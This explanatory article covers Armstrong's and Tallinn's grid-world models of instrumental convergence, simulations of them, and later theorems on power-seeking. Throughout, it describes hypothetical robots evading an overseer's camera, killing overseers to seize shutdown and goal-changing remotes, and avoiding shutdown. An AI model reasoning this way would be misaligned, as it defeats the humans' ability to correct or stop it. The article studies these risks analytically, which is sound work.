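# Stuart Armstrong's toy model of convergent instrumental goals

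## The idea of shared instrumental goals and the box-pushing robot

Stuart Armstrong's toy model of convergent instrumental goals is a thought experiment about robots that push boxes around a small grid world. Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it in 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Toy model*, a short post, is meant to illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. It uses words and pictures, without equations, and builds on two earlier grid worlds, one by Armstrong and one by the programmer and philanthropist Jaan Tallinn.

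An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. If someone buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. Someone travelling to a job interview may need a ticket too. For a machine, "wants" can simply mean that it picks the actions that score best by its goal.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

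The argument for machines goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. He also explained the reasoning in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Armstrong's post lists six drives, and Omohundro's reasons for them are roughly as follows.

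- Self-improve. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient pays the cost once and performs better for the rest of its existence.
- Be rational. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever ending up better off by its own standards, and rivals can exploit such inconsistencies to take its money.
- Protect the utility function, which is the rule that gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to make as high as possible. If someone rewrites the chess robot's rule so that checkers counts too, the robot will play less chess, and by its present rule that is a loss.
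- Prevent counterfeit utility. A robot that merely maximises a tally of wins in its memory could raise the tally without playing, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and refused food. A robot whose goal concerns games actually won gains nothing that way.
- Protect itself. A robot that someone has unplugged wins no more games.
- Acquire resources and use them efficiently. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and thrift makes them go further.

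The chess robot is dangerous because nothing in its utility function counts against killing. If an engineer keeps trying to unplug it, killing the engineer scores well. Omohundro did allow for unusual cases in which a system would change its own goals. For instance, it might come to value retaliation even when retaliating sets back its other goals, and show its rivals this change so that its threats are credible.

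Armstrong had examined this argument a few years before he built his own model. In *AI prediction case study 5*, which presents joint work with Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, he split it into a weak claim, that an AI system of generic design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. He thought Omohundro had made a solid case for the weak claim, but that the strong one needed extra assumptions. Many people don't try to become more rational, and many turn down high-powered careers. For the strong claim to hold, either AI systems must have different motivations from these people, or the people would have to change if they became superintelligent. The pressure to become rational is also weaker where there are no competitors ready to exploit every inconsistency. But Armstrong thought the argument could be useful even if it turned out to be wrong as a forecast.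 Economists' supply and demand curves describe simplified people, and Omohundro's drives could similarly describe simplified AI systems, leaving designers to explain how a particular system would differ.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he began by arguing that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which seems to make the behaviour of an unfamiliar AI system unpredictable. Instrumental convergence makes it somewhat more predictable. Bostrom's thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the clearest example, because an agent whose goal lies some way in the future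 can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, whether or not it values its own existence.

Bostrom considered the underlying idea the same as Omohundro's, but he avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody has a drive to do it. He mainly claimed that some instrumental goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. He argued separately that many agents are likely to pursue them, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals.

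### A robot, six boxes and a camera

In September 2015 Armstrong described a simplified agent of his own. Tallinn had suggested a toy model of the "control problem", which is how to keep an AI system in check when its goals differ from those of the people in charge of it. The toy model was meant to let people analyse the problem without loaded words such as "autonomy", "consciousness" and "intentionality".

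The world is a small grid with six boxes and a hole in the bottom right corner. The programmers want a robot to push one box into the hole and then stop. They give it a reward of 1 once the task is over and the robot is off, and subtract a tiny amount ε for every step. As a safeguard, a camera in the bottom left corner looks along the bottom row and switches the robot off as soon as it detects a box in the hole.

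Noise spoils the plan, because each box in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of registering as a success. With n boxes in the hole, the robot misses its reward only if all of them fail to register, which happens with probability 0.01ⁿ. The expected reward before step costs is therefore 1 − 0.01ⁿ, which is 0.99 for one box, 0.9999 for two and 1 − 10⁻¹² for six. Every extra box raises the expected reward, so a small flaw in the reward gives the robot a reason to push six boxes into the hole instead of one.

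The second box adds only 0.0099, though, and the sixth about 10⁻¹⁰, so the robot goes for all six only if the penalty for the extra steps is smaller than these gains. With ε at 0.001, a second box that took ten more steps would incur a penalty of 0.01, which is more than it adds. Armstrong needs ε to be tiny, and he simply stipulates that it is.

A robot that doesn't know about the camera pushes in one box and the camera switches it off, as the designers intended. If the robot can predict its controller, it can arrange things so that the controller does not react until all the boxes are in. Armstrong added that the robot need not understand the camera, since a system could arrive at the same behaviour by pure trial and error. It also doesn't need much freedom of action. The outcome was the same when he imagined splitting the robot into one program that only names the next box to push and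 another that obediently pushes it.

One commenter objected that the problem is trivial if the controller can simulate the robot and prevent whatever it is about to do. Armstrong responded by assuming that the robot can also simulate the controller. Two programs that simulate each other and react to the results will not reach an answer except in special cases, so the controller can no longer predict the robot.

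Another commenter asked why anyone would write such a reward when it would have been easy to give points for the first box and deduct them for any more. One reply conceded that a model simple enough to make the mismatch obvious is also easy to dismiss. A second suggested that a robot that has learned in a noisy environment might be only 99.9 per cent sure that the box it sees in the hole is really there, and would add more boxes to be safe. The response was that a penalty for surplus boxes would outweigh so small a doubt. This is true in Armstrong's version, where any guaranteed penalty above 0.0099 for each surplus box makes one box the best choice. The model therefore shows what follows from a flawed reward, but it gives no reason to think that such flaws are common or hard to avoid.

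### Tallinn's version

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had begun funding research on AI risk, and Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts his gifts to Armstrong's institute at more than $310,000. He wanted toy models for much the same reason that Bostrom avoided "drive". In the abstract of his talk *Toy Models of Superintelligence Control Problem*, posted in May 2016, Tallinn (2016) complained that people who try to imagine a human-level AI "shoehorn" ideas from human psychology into it, such as volition and evil intent. Simple systems of several agents show many of the same problems, and nobody is tempted to credit them with malice. He told Popular Science that what matters is what an AI system does, and gave the example of a thermostat, which no one would call conscious but which is very inconvenient to be up against in a room set to minus 30 degrees.

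His own grid world, which he presented at a meetup in January 2016, is simpler than Armstrong's and harsher. Sats (2017), in *Visualization of the AI Control Problem*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Tartu, records the rules. There is a robot, a human, some boxes and a delivery zone. The human cannot move or push boxes but can switch the robot off at any time. If the robot enters the human's square, it eliminates the human. The rewards are these:

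| | Each move | Boxes delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −1 | +100 for the first box only |
| Robot | −1 | +100 for every box |

The human does best if the robot delivers one box by a short route and then shuts off. With three boxes on the grid, the robot can earn at most 100 points while the human is in place and up to 300 once the human is gone, minus one point per move in either case. The robot therefore scores more by eliminating the human as long as the detour and the two further deliveries take fewer than 200 extra moves. On the ten-by-ten grid that Sats used, no square is more than 18 moves from any other if nothing blocks the way, so the extra moves come to well under 200. The robot in Armstrong's 2015 model evaded its controller for a gain of about a hundredth of a point.

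Tallinn also dropped the story about noise. The robot simply has a different goal from the human, with no explanation of how it came to have one. This leaves the commenter's complaint about the badly written reward unanswered, but it makes the conflict much simpler. Getting rid of the off switch is now an ordinary move that takes extra steps but lets the robot collect more boxes, and one can ask whether the move is worthwhile for any given goal. *Toy model* uses the same setup, with the human as agent A, the overseer, and the robot as agent B, the box collector.

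### What happened when people ran it

Several people turned these worlds into working programs, starting with the writer Gwern Branwen and a programmer who goes by FeepingCreature. In their *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a deep Q-network (a neural network that learns from experience how much reward each move tends to bring) controls the robot in Armstrong's 2015 grid. Branwen lowered the success probability from 0.99 to 0.8 because the original figure made learning much slower. The program also gives a reward for each box as it goes in, so six boxes earn 4.8 points on average and one earns 0.8, a far stronger incentive to deliver extra boxes than in Armstrong's version. The network seemed to learn to deliver a box within 3,000 actions, and by 30,000 it seemed to have learned to block the camera's line of sight with a box first, though Branwen found it "hard to tell what the DQN is thinking".

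In *AI Risk Demos*, Branwen later estimated the learning time at perhaps 100,000 trials and worried that the demonstration taught the wrong lesson. A network of this kind finds the bad strategy only by stumbling on it repeatedly, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that somebody would notice and shut it down. A program that plans ahead by searching through a model of the grid could find the same strategy without ever having tried it. It might also look perfectly safe while its model left out the human, then change its behaviour abruptly once the model improved.

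Armstrong later wrote a program that supports part of this. He simplified his 2015 world enough for a computer to calculate the value of every move in every position, then varied how many steps ahead the robot could plan. At depth 0 it moves at random. At depth 3 it ends its own run quickly to avoid losing points. At depth 6 it works out how to get one box into the hole, and the camera then turns it off. It first gets round the camera at depth 17, to get two boxes into the hole, and at depth 20 it carries out the full plan as efficiently as possible. Over a wide range of depths below 17, the robot does roughly what its designers intended, and there is no sign in its behaviour of the coming change.

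The Tartu thesis covers the web page for a project that Tallinn commissioned from the university's computational neuroscience lab. Sats reports that the network controlling the robot assigned higher values to positions near a box, or near the delivery zone when the robot was carrying one, and that the values also rose sharply when the human was gone. The network was unfinished, had no memory and, by Sats's account, was not behaving very intelligently. The rise when the human was gone also follows from the reward table, since the programmed human switched the robot off after one delivery. The result confirms that a system can learn the arithmetic of its rewards, which few people would have doubted.

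All of these programs give the robot some version of the same final goal, which is to get more boxes delivered than the human wants. They can show that a robot with that goal has reason to disable its overseer, but they cannot show convergence, because that requires robots with different final goals. Armstrong's 2016 post adds three robots with other final goals to Tallinn's world.

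## Four robots, two remote controls and what each robot wants

The four robots in *Toy model* differ only in their final goals. Armstrong labels them B, B-, BA and BA#.

- The box collector (B) scores for every box it pushes into the marked square. Each delivered box disappears, so the square never fills up.
- The opposite agent (B-) has exactly the reverse goal, so every delivered box counts against it.
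- The one-box agent (BA) has the same goal as the overseers, which is one box in the square and no more.
- The guardian (BA#) has no interest in boxes. It aims to keep as many overseers as possible safe.

### Remotes, shoes and a crystal ball

The grid is larger than Tallinn's and has two overseers. One holds a remote control that can switch off any robot. The other holds a remote that can replace any robot's goal with another robot's goal, for instance turning a box collector into a guardian. A robot that runs over an overseer gains that overseer's remote.

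There are also two objects that any robot can pick up. A pair of winged shoes makes it much faster than the others. A crystal ball makes it better at predicting them, which Armstrong suggests modelling by letting the holder move last, after seeing the others' choices. If the robots could see only part of the grid, the ball could instead reveal all of it.

Armstrong matches these objects to Omohundro's drives as follows.

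| Object | Drive it stands for |
|---|---|
| Crystal ball | Self-improve; be rational |
| Winged shoes | Acquire resources; use them efficiently, if the shoes have only a limited number of charges |
| Either remote, if it works on every robot | Acquire resources |
| Switch-off remote that works on one robot only | Protect itself, when that robot goes after it |
| Goal-changing remote that works on one robot only | Protect the utility function; prevent counterfeit utility, when that robot goes after it |

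The last two rows separate self-protection and goal-protection from a general appetite for resources. A robot might want a remote that works on everyone simply as a weapon. But a switch-off remote that works only on the box collector is useless to the box collector, which could only switch itself off with it. If the box collector fetches this remote anyway and never presses the button, it must be trying to protect itself by keeping anyone else from using it. A goal-changing remote that works on only one robot tests for goal-protection in the same way.

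The other matches are looser. Omohundro's case for rationality was about inconsistent preferences, and an agent that drives in circles between three cities could keep doing so even if it could foresee the future. Counterfeit utility is not easy to find in the model either. Perhaps the best example is a box collector that uses the remote to turn itself into an opposite agent, which gets a perfect score by doing nothing. A box collector that cares about boxes would not do this.

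### Each robot alone with the overseers

Armstrong gives no payoffs, so it is hard to tell how much his verdicts depend on the details. One way to check is to use Tallinn's rewards of 100 points for each box and minus 1 point for each move. Suppose there are three boxes, each box takes 10 moves to deliver, and reaching an overseer takes 12 moves. These distances are made up for illustration, not taken from Armstrong or Tallinn.

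Armstrong carries over the result of Tallinn's model for the box collector, and the calculation gives the same result. A box collector that obeys delivers one box before the overseer switches it off, and earns 100 − 10 = 90. If it first removes the overseer who holds the off switch, it earns 300 − 30 − 12 = 258. It could use another 12 moves to remove the second overseer so that nobody can change its goal, and it would still earn 246.

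Armstrong first says that the opposite agent would want to neutralise the overseers even more than the box collector would, because its goal conflicts more with theirs. He then reconsiders. The opposite agent would certainly want to neutralise them if they could move boxes themselves or create new agents that could, but otherwise they are no threat to it. With a reward of −100 per box, a solitary opposite agent that stands still scores 0, its maximum. It still scores 0 if someone switches it off, so it has no reason to attack anyone or even to protect itself.

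The goal-changing remote arguably gives the opposite agent a reason to take the remote away, though Armstrong does not mention this. An overseer who wants a box delivered could turn the opposite agent into a one-box agent, which would then deliver a box. That would be a loss of 100 points under the robot's present goal, so a chance of more than about 12 per cent of this happening would justify a 12-move trip to take the remote.

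The one-box agent has the same goal as the overseers, and Armstrong agrees that it would leave them alone if they fully understood the situation. But he thinks it would want to kill them if there was any chance that they would shut it down before it had finished. That is right if killing them loses no points. If moves lose points, the chance of a shutdown has to be large enough to outweigh the points lost by killing them. Let p be the probability that an overseer stops the robot before it delivers its box, and suppose the robot loses 10 points for its 10 moves whether or not it is stopped. Going straight for the box scores 100(1 − p) − 10 on average. Killing the overseer first scores 100 − 10 − 12 = 78, which is better only when p is above 12 per cent.

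Even this calculation overstates the plan's value, because it treats the trip to the overseer as safe. If the overseer is equally likely to press the button at every move, the robot faces 12 dangerous moves on the way to the overseer and only 10 on the way to finishing its job, so it should just deliver the box. It has a motive to attack only if the overseer is closer than the end of the task, or if the danger comes late.

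Armstrong adds that the one-box agent might kill the overseers after its delivery, to reduce the risk that they cause more boxes to go in. This assumes that the agent is penalized for extra boxes. Under Tallinn's rewards for the human, extra boxes make no difference, so killing the overseers would waste the robot's moves.

Armstrong's most surprising conclusion in the post concerns the guardian, which looks like the safest of the four robots. He argues that it would kill one overseer to preserve the other if the overseers were likely to take risks in future, such as building a box collector, and the killing would prevent this. If each overseer would otherwise survive with probability q, leaving both alone saves 2q overseers on average, while killing one to make the other certainly safe saves exactly one. Killing one saves more overseers on average only if q is below one half, meaning that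 each is more likely to die than survive. If the killing raised the survivor's chances only to 80 per cent, q would have to be below 40 per cent.

Armstrong calls his results up to this point "only mildly supportive" of convergent instrumental goals and complains that everything seems very situational. The calculations support this, since the box collector has a strong reason to attack, while the other three robots have one only under particular conditions.

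### All four robots together

To fix this, he puts one copy of each robot on the grid and assumes that the overseers are much less capable than the robots. One could model this by having the overseers occasionally press a random button on their remotes.

In this world, Armstrong argues, the box collector, the opposite agent and the one-box agent would all want to kill both overseers and take their remotes, using the shoes and the crystal ball. They would want this even if the remotes worked only on them, because they would need to survive to pursue their goals, although none of those goals includes self-preservation. The guardian would behave almost identically, except that it would kill only one overseer and then use the captured remote to shut down or change the other robots. Armstrong concludes that the richer and more competitive the environment, and the higher the rewards for success,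 the more agents will be pushed towards the same instrumental behaviour, even if it temporarily goes against their motivations.

The new arrangement makes the biggest difference to the opposite agent. Alone, it could do no better than stand still. Now it loses 300 points if it stands still while a box collector delivers all three boxes, but only 12 if it spends 12 moves seizing the off switch and then shuts the collector down. Even a 4 per cent chance that the collector will deliver all three boxes would justify the trip. The opposite agent now also has a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot stop anyone once it is off.

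Random button presses endanger the one-box agent in a way that well-informed overseers did not, and the box collector may push in boxes that nobody else wants. The guardian has to protect two people from three robots that all have reasons to run them over, so a survival chance below one half no longer seems far-fetched. Its best plan starts with killing the overseer who holds the off switch and shutting down the other three robots. But the surviving overseer would still be pressing random buttons on the goal-changing remote, and one of them would turn the guardian into a box collector. To keep the survivor safe, the guardian should probably switch itself off as well, which would be a strange result for a model of self-protection.

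Armstrong says that instrumental convergence is generally much stronger in richer environments, but his second scenario does not really test this. It keeps the same grid, shoes and ball, but adds rivals and makes the overseers erratic, and both changes create threats. A world richer in other ways, with more space or more boxes than anyone could use, might give the robots less to fight over. The model supports the claim about competition much better than the claim about richness.

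Because the robots want the same things, they also come into conflict. Only one of them can hold the switch-off remote, and whichever gets it can shut down the other three, so all four will race for it. Later experiments with learning agents found something similar. According to *Summary of the sequence*, a forum post about instrumental convergence among several agents, two agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the experimenters actively tried to align those goals. Armstrong's one-box agent suggests that agents can conflict even when they share a final goal. It has exactly the same final goal as the overseers but may still attack them, because it cannot trust them to act sensibly on it.

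Rivals can also weaken the drive to protect one's goals. *Toy model* treats a robot that guards the goal-changing remote and never uses it as the clear case of this drive. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions when other agents' actions depend on an agent's goals. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Something similar could happen on the grid. If the one-box agent is about to switch off the box collector, the collector might do better to use the remote on itself and become a second one-box agent, because even by its original goal, it is better for one box to go in than none.

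### When attacking the overseers pays

All the sums above follow roughly the same rule. A robot gains by removing a threat when the probability of the threat, multiplied by what the robot would lose, exceeds what it gives up to remove the threat. The robot's final goal affects only the size of the loss. This is why robots with goals as different as "more boxes" and "no boxes" can have reason to make the same trip across the grid, and why a solitary opposite agent with nothing to lose stays where it is.

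Convergence in the model requires a threat and an easy way to remove it. Rivals contribute to convergence by creating threats for robots that would otherwise face none.

The AI researcher Alex Turner describes a world with no such threat in *Lower stakes alignment scenario*. A person gives an AI system its utility function, and the two then live in separate halves of the universe that cannot affect each other. The system may still have a badly specified goal and make a mess of its own half. But if it chooses actions by their causal effects, it has no reason to kill the person or seek power over them. Turner thinks the inference from smart AI to danger for humans usually holds, and he offers this extreme case to show how it can fail.

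Branwen's *AI Risk Demos* makes a similar point about what a robot must give up to remove a threat. Suppose an overseer will switch the robot off after a fixed time, and the robot can use one move, losing one point, to make itself immune. If it can always reach the overseer before time runs out, immunity is not worth the point. If its movements are slightly random, it might arrive too late, so immunity becomes more attractive, but it is worth the point only if the randomness is large enough.

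### Weak points of the model

Armstrong picked the four goals himself, and three of them are about the same boxes. Four examples cannot show what is typical of the wide range of goals that Bostrom's thesis covers. Only later theorems established results about most reward functions.

The missing payoffs are a more serious problem because some of the verdicts depend on them. A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post, *A toy model of the control problem*, asked how much the first box was worth to the overseer and what the penalty was for additional ones. The reply was that these values weren't needed, since the overseer in that model follows a fixed rule. That answer doesn't work for the 2016 version, because the one-box agent has the overseers' goal, and whether it should kill them after its delivery depends on the penalty for additional boxes. The phrase "exactly the opposite goal" is also ambiguous.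 If it also reverses the penalty for moving, the opposite agent earns a point for every move, so it would do best to keep moving forever and stay well away from the off switch.

Conclusions that seem obvious can also turn out to be wrong once someone writes the rules down. A commenter on *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, Armstrong's account of his own program, remembered trying to get an earlier demo to behave deceptively, only to find that under its rules the robot's best move was to do exactly what the humans wanted.

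Armstrong also does not work out how the robots would interact. He says negotiations among several agents are hard to model, and mentions blackmail and Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own) as possible complications. He still thinks it is clear what each agent would want to do. He may be right, but what an agent would want to do unopposed can be very different from its best strategy against three others. For example, a slow robot that expects to lose the race for the remotes might be better off hiding or striking a deal.

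Three of the four robots care about the overseers mainly because the overseers hold the remotes. If the remotes were lying on the floor, these robots could pick them up and leave the overseers alone, unless the overseers could interfere in some other way. Armstrong builds the link between seeking control and killing people into the rules by making a fatal collision the only way to get a remote. The guardian values the overseers for their own sake and converges only in part, since it kills one person, and only to save the second, where the other robots would kill two.

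Armstrong defends the model's simplicity by saying that simple environments are good for illustrating concepts, and he had called his 2015 version "a toy model of excessive simplicity". This defence seems fair for the idea that self-protection can come from a goal that doesn't include it. The opposite agent illustrates this particularly well, because readers can see its interest in staying switched on appear when the box collector arrives.

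### Later use

The post seems to have had little influence of its own. It drew only two comments, one praising the examples and diagrams and the other thanking the reader. Nobody appears to have turned the four-robot world into a working program. The web page Sats built for Tallinn's project could display several robots and humans at once, but the program behind it could not yet run them.

Simpler related models have been used more in teaching. Google DeepMind's safety course uses the 2015 robot and camera to introduce instrumental subgoals. In an exercise from Shah, Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, students then design their own example, perhaps one where a system tries to stay in operation or to stop people from changing its goal. The Doom Debates podcast episode *Toy Model of the AI Control Problem* (2025) presents Tallinn's slides on the box-pushing robot.

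Researchers have also experimented with another of Armstrong's 2016 toy models, in which an agent cooperates with its supervisor while it is weak and turns on the supervisor once it is strong. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, could not get a neural network to learn this behaviour naturally, even after changing the rewards to favour it. Once the network had learned the task the supervisor wanted, it stopped exploring and never found the more rewarding alternative.

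## What the theorems on resources and power prove

Later mathematical work studies classes of goals instead of Armstrong's four hand-picked ones. One approach deals with resources and another with keeping options open, and both mostly concern a single agent.

### An agent among separate regions

The first theorems came out in November 2015, shortly before Armstrong's post. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wanted to state Omohundro's argument mathematically. They warn that readers who already find the argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

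The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region and divides a pool of resources among the regions. Some actions are possible only where the agent has put the right resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource might be energy, a technique, or the means of travelling to another region. When the agent halts, it scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

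Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer with the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that produces new resources without a lasting loss of existing ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them.

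By Theorem 1, if an optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused to carry out a cheap lunch in the indifferent region, then some optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This result is weak, because another strategy that leaves the region alone may be just as good. Theorem 2 is stronger. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without using anything from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy includes at least one resource-producing action in the region. A strategy that takes nothing from the region can't be optimal in this case, because it scores at most u elsewhere and the region's own score is the same either way.

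Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. If the region's state can change the agent's total by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds as long as the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δ.

In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It maximizes the number of 1s in the regions it values. Suppose it values region A, which has four 0s, and is indifferent to region B, which has four bits of any kind. If it leaves B alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to flip the other two, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all of B, it can flip all of A and end up with four.

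Now suppose B's bits are all 1s and the agent values each of them at w, compared with 1 for each in A. Leaving B alone scores 2 + 4w and stripping it scores 4, so the agent strips B when w is below one half. Above one half it leaves B alone, but only because B already looks the way the agent wants. If the people in B cared about keeping the pattern 0101, the agent would still have reason to flip or burn the 0s.

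Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that richer supplies of energy elsewhere aren't enough to show that the agent will leave people alone. Someone who expects it to do so has to show that stripping people's region uses more resources than it yields. Similarly, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking their resources would.

This follows from the model, but the model has no penalty for taking longer. The agent can act in every region at once and only the final state counts, so work in a poor region never delays work in a rich one, whereas a detour on the grid loses points.

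The theorem fits one of Armstrong's exceptions. A solitary opposite agent already gets its best possible score without the off switch, so no plan can beat u and Theorem 2 does not apply. The model is of little use for his second scenario, though. Other agents appear only as part of a region's behaviour, which the agent is assumed to know how to predict. The agent itself is outside the universe, so its own "death" has to be added as a special rule, for example that it loses all its useful actions if some region enters a certain state.

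### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study options instead of resources in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states in which the agent's action in each state determines, perhaps with some randomness, the next state. A reward function R gives every state a number. Rewards t steps away are multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total under a given reward function.

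POWER measures how good a position a state is for an agent whose goal is not yet settled. Write V*(s) for the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state s. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent's choices don't affect the reward of the state it starts in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

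Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to a second state and stay there, it picks the better one, and the larger of the two rewards averages 2/3. If it could visit the second state only every other step, its POWER would be between these values, about 7/12 for a very patient agent.

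For a very patient agent that can settle in any of n states, the figure is n/(n + 1). The second state adds 1/6, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001.

### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. If the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to get a result that doesn't depend on one such assumption.

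In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one resting state, where the agent can stay forever, and the right branch leads to two. A reward function that gives 10 to the left state and 5 and 0 to the two right states favours left. Swapping the 10 and the 5 produces a reward function that favours right. The same swap works on every reward function that favours left, and different functions stay different after it, because swapping again restores the originals. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. In general, the argument requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller branch's options, so that swapping the labels of states turns each option on the smaller branch into one on the larger.

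The main result, Theorem 6.13, applies this to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on the pattern of states the agent settles into. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, and no other pattern worth choosing shares any states with either. Then for most reward functions, the larger set does at least as well as the smaller one.

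"Most" has a precise but fairly weak meaning here. It means that, for any reward function, among all the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Ties count for neither side, and every version counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it. If the two sets are the same size, "most" can hold in both directions. The theorem therefore adds that the reverse claim fails when the larger set has a spare option that is the best choice for some reward function.

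Shutdown is the most important application. Suppose a patient agent can end up either shut down or in any of n other resting states. Suppose also that the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, with no ties. Each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 1/4 when n is 3 and 1/100 when n is 99.

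The same calculation applies to every other resting state. A robot with 99 alternatives is just as unlikely to want to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room. But it can cross that spot and move on, whereas it cannot leave shutdown, so an agent that doesn't want to stay shut down must avoid shutdown altogether.

The size of n also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If shutdown is a single state with 99 alternatives, the agent prefers it one time in a hundred. If the modeller also records where the agent was when it shut down, and there are 99 possible places, shutdown becomes 99 states and the agent prefers one of them half the time.

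Seeking more POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to a state with access to three resting states, and another leads to a state with access to only two of them. The first state has POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first path is a detour to the two shared resting states, so it is optimal only when the third is the best, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

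### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality and covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if reshuffling the setting reliably redirects it from the first set to the second.

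A simplified game of Pac-Man illustrates this. The game can end with death by ghost, a cherry or an apple, and there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A reward-maximising player chooses death in two of them and fruit in the other four. In general, suppose that n different reshuffles of a decision procedure's settings each redirect it from one set of outcomes to a second set. If the reshuffles never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first.

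The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many shuffles would favour the larger set as the smaller one. Under the stronger bound, a reward-maximising agent with n other resting states prefers shutdown in at most 1/(n + 1) of the shuffles that produce a clear preference. This figure no longer depends on independent random rewards, although it still counts every shuffle equally.

The class of retargetable procedures is so broad that it includes one that ignores rewards and picks an ending at random. This procedure survives Pac-Man two times in three, so it tends to seek power by Turner and Tadepalli's definition, though it has no goal that survival would serve. The theorem is about which outcomes a procedure reaches, and instrumental reasoning is only one way to reach them. The theorem does not cover a player that always walks into the ghost, because that player is not retargetable.

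How retargetable a learning system is depends on its skill. In the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a deep Q-network of the kind Branwen used explores so badly that no reward for collecting items gets it out of the first room. A better algorithm might reach three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. It would learn to stay in the first room if the key there were worth more than the sword, and to leave if the rewards were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable. Armstrong's planning program is consistent with this, since it got round the camera only once it could look 17 steps ahead.

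### The four robots again

The theorems support Armstrong's claim about richness better than his claim about competition, while his grid does the opposite. If a richer environment is one that offers more lasting options to an agent that stays switched on, then the share of reward functions that favour shutdown falls as the environment gets richer. This is an exact version of a claim that Armstrong could only state. But the proofs don't involve competition. An overseer or a rival robot can appear in a Markov decision process only as a fixed rule about what happens next, much like the camera in the 2015 model.

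The theorem on average reward also leaves out the penalty for extra moves that made Armstrong's results so sensitive to detail. Suppose the one-box agent earned a reward at every step, forever, once its box was in. A 12-move detour would not lower its average reward, so any chance of an early shutdown would justify removing the overseer if the detour were safe.

The opposite agent is an example of what is lost in moving from four goals to whole classes of goals. When it is alone on the grid, it is indifferent to shutdown, and the definition of "most" ignores such ties. Shuffling its rewards gives versions that also care where the robot stands or whether the overseer is alive. Goals that concern only boxes produce many exact ties, because they assign the same value to all states with the same number of delivered boxes, whereas random independent rewards almost never produce one.

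In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to make the results more general. He objects that the existing theorems assume particular kinds of goals, such as discounted sums of rewards, or particular rules for how regions and resources work. His own version uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting too, but that ranking many pairs of options by power requires knowing something about the agent's final goal. The symmetry argument has a similar limit, since it cannot rank two branches when neither contains a copy of the other.

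### Power among several agents

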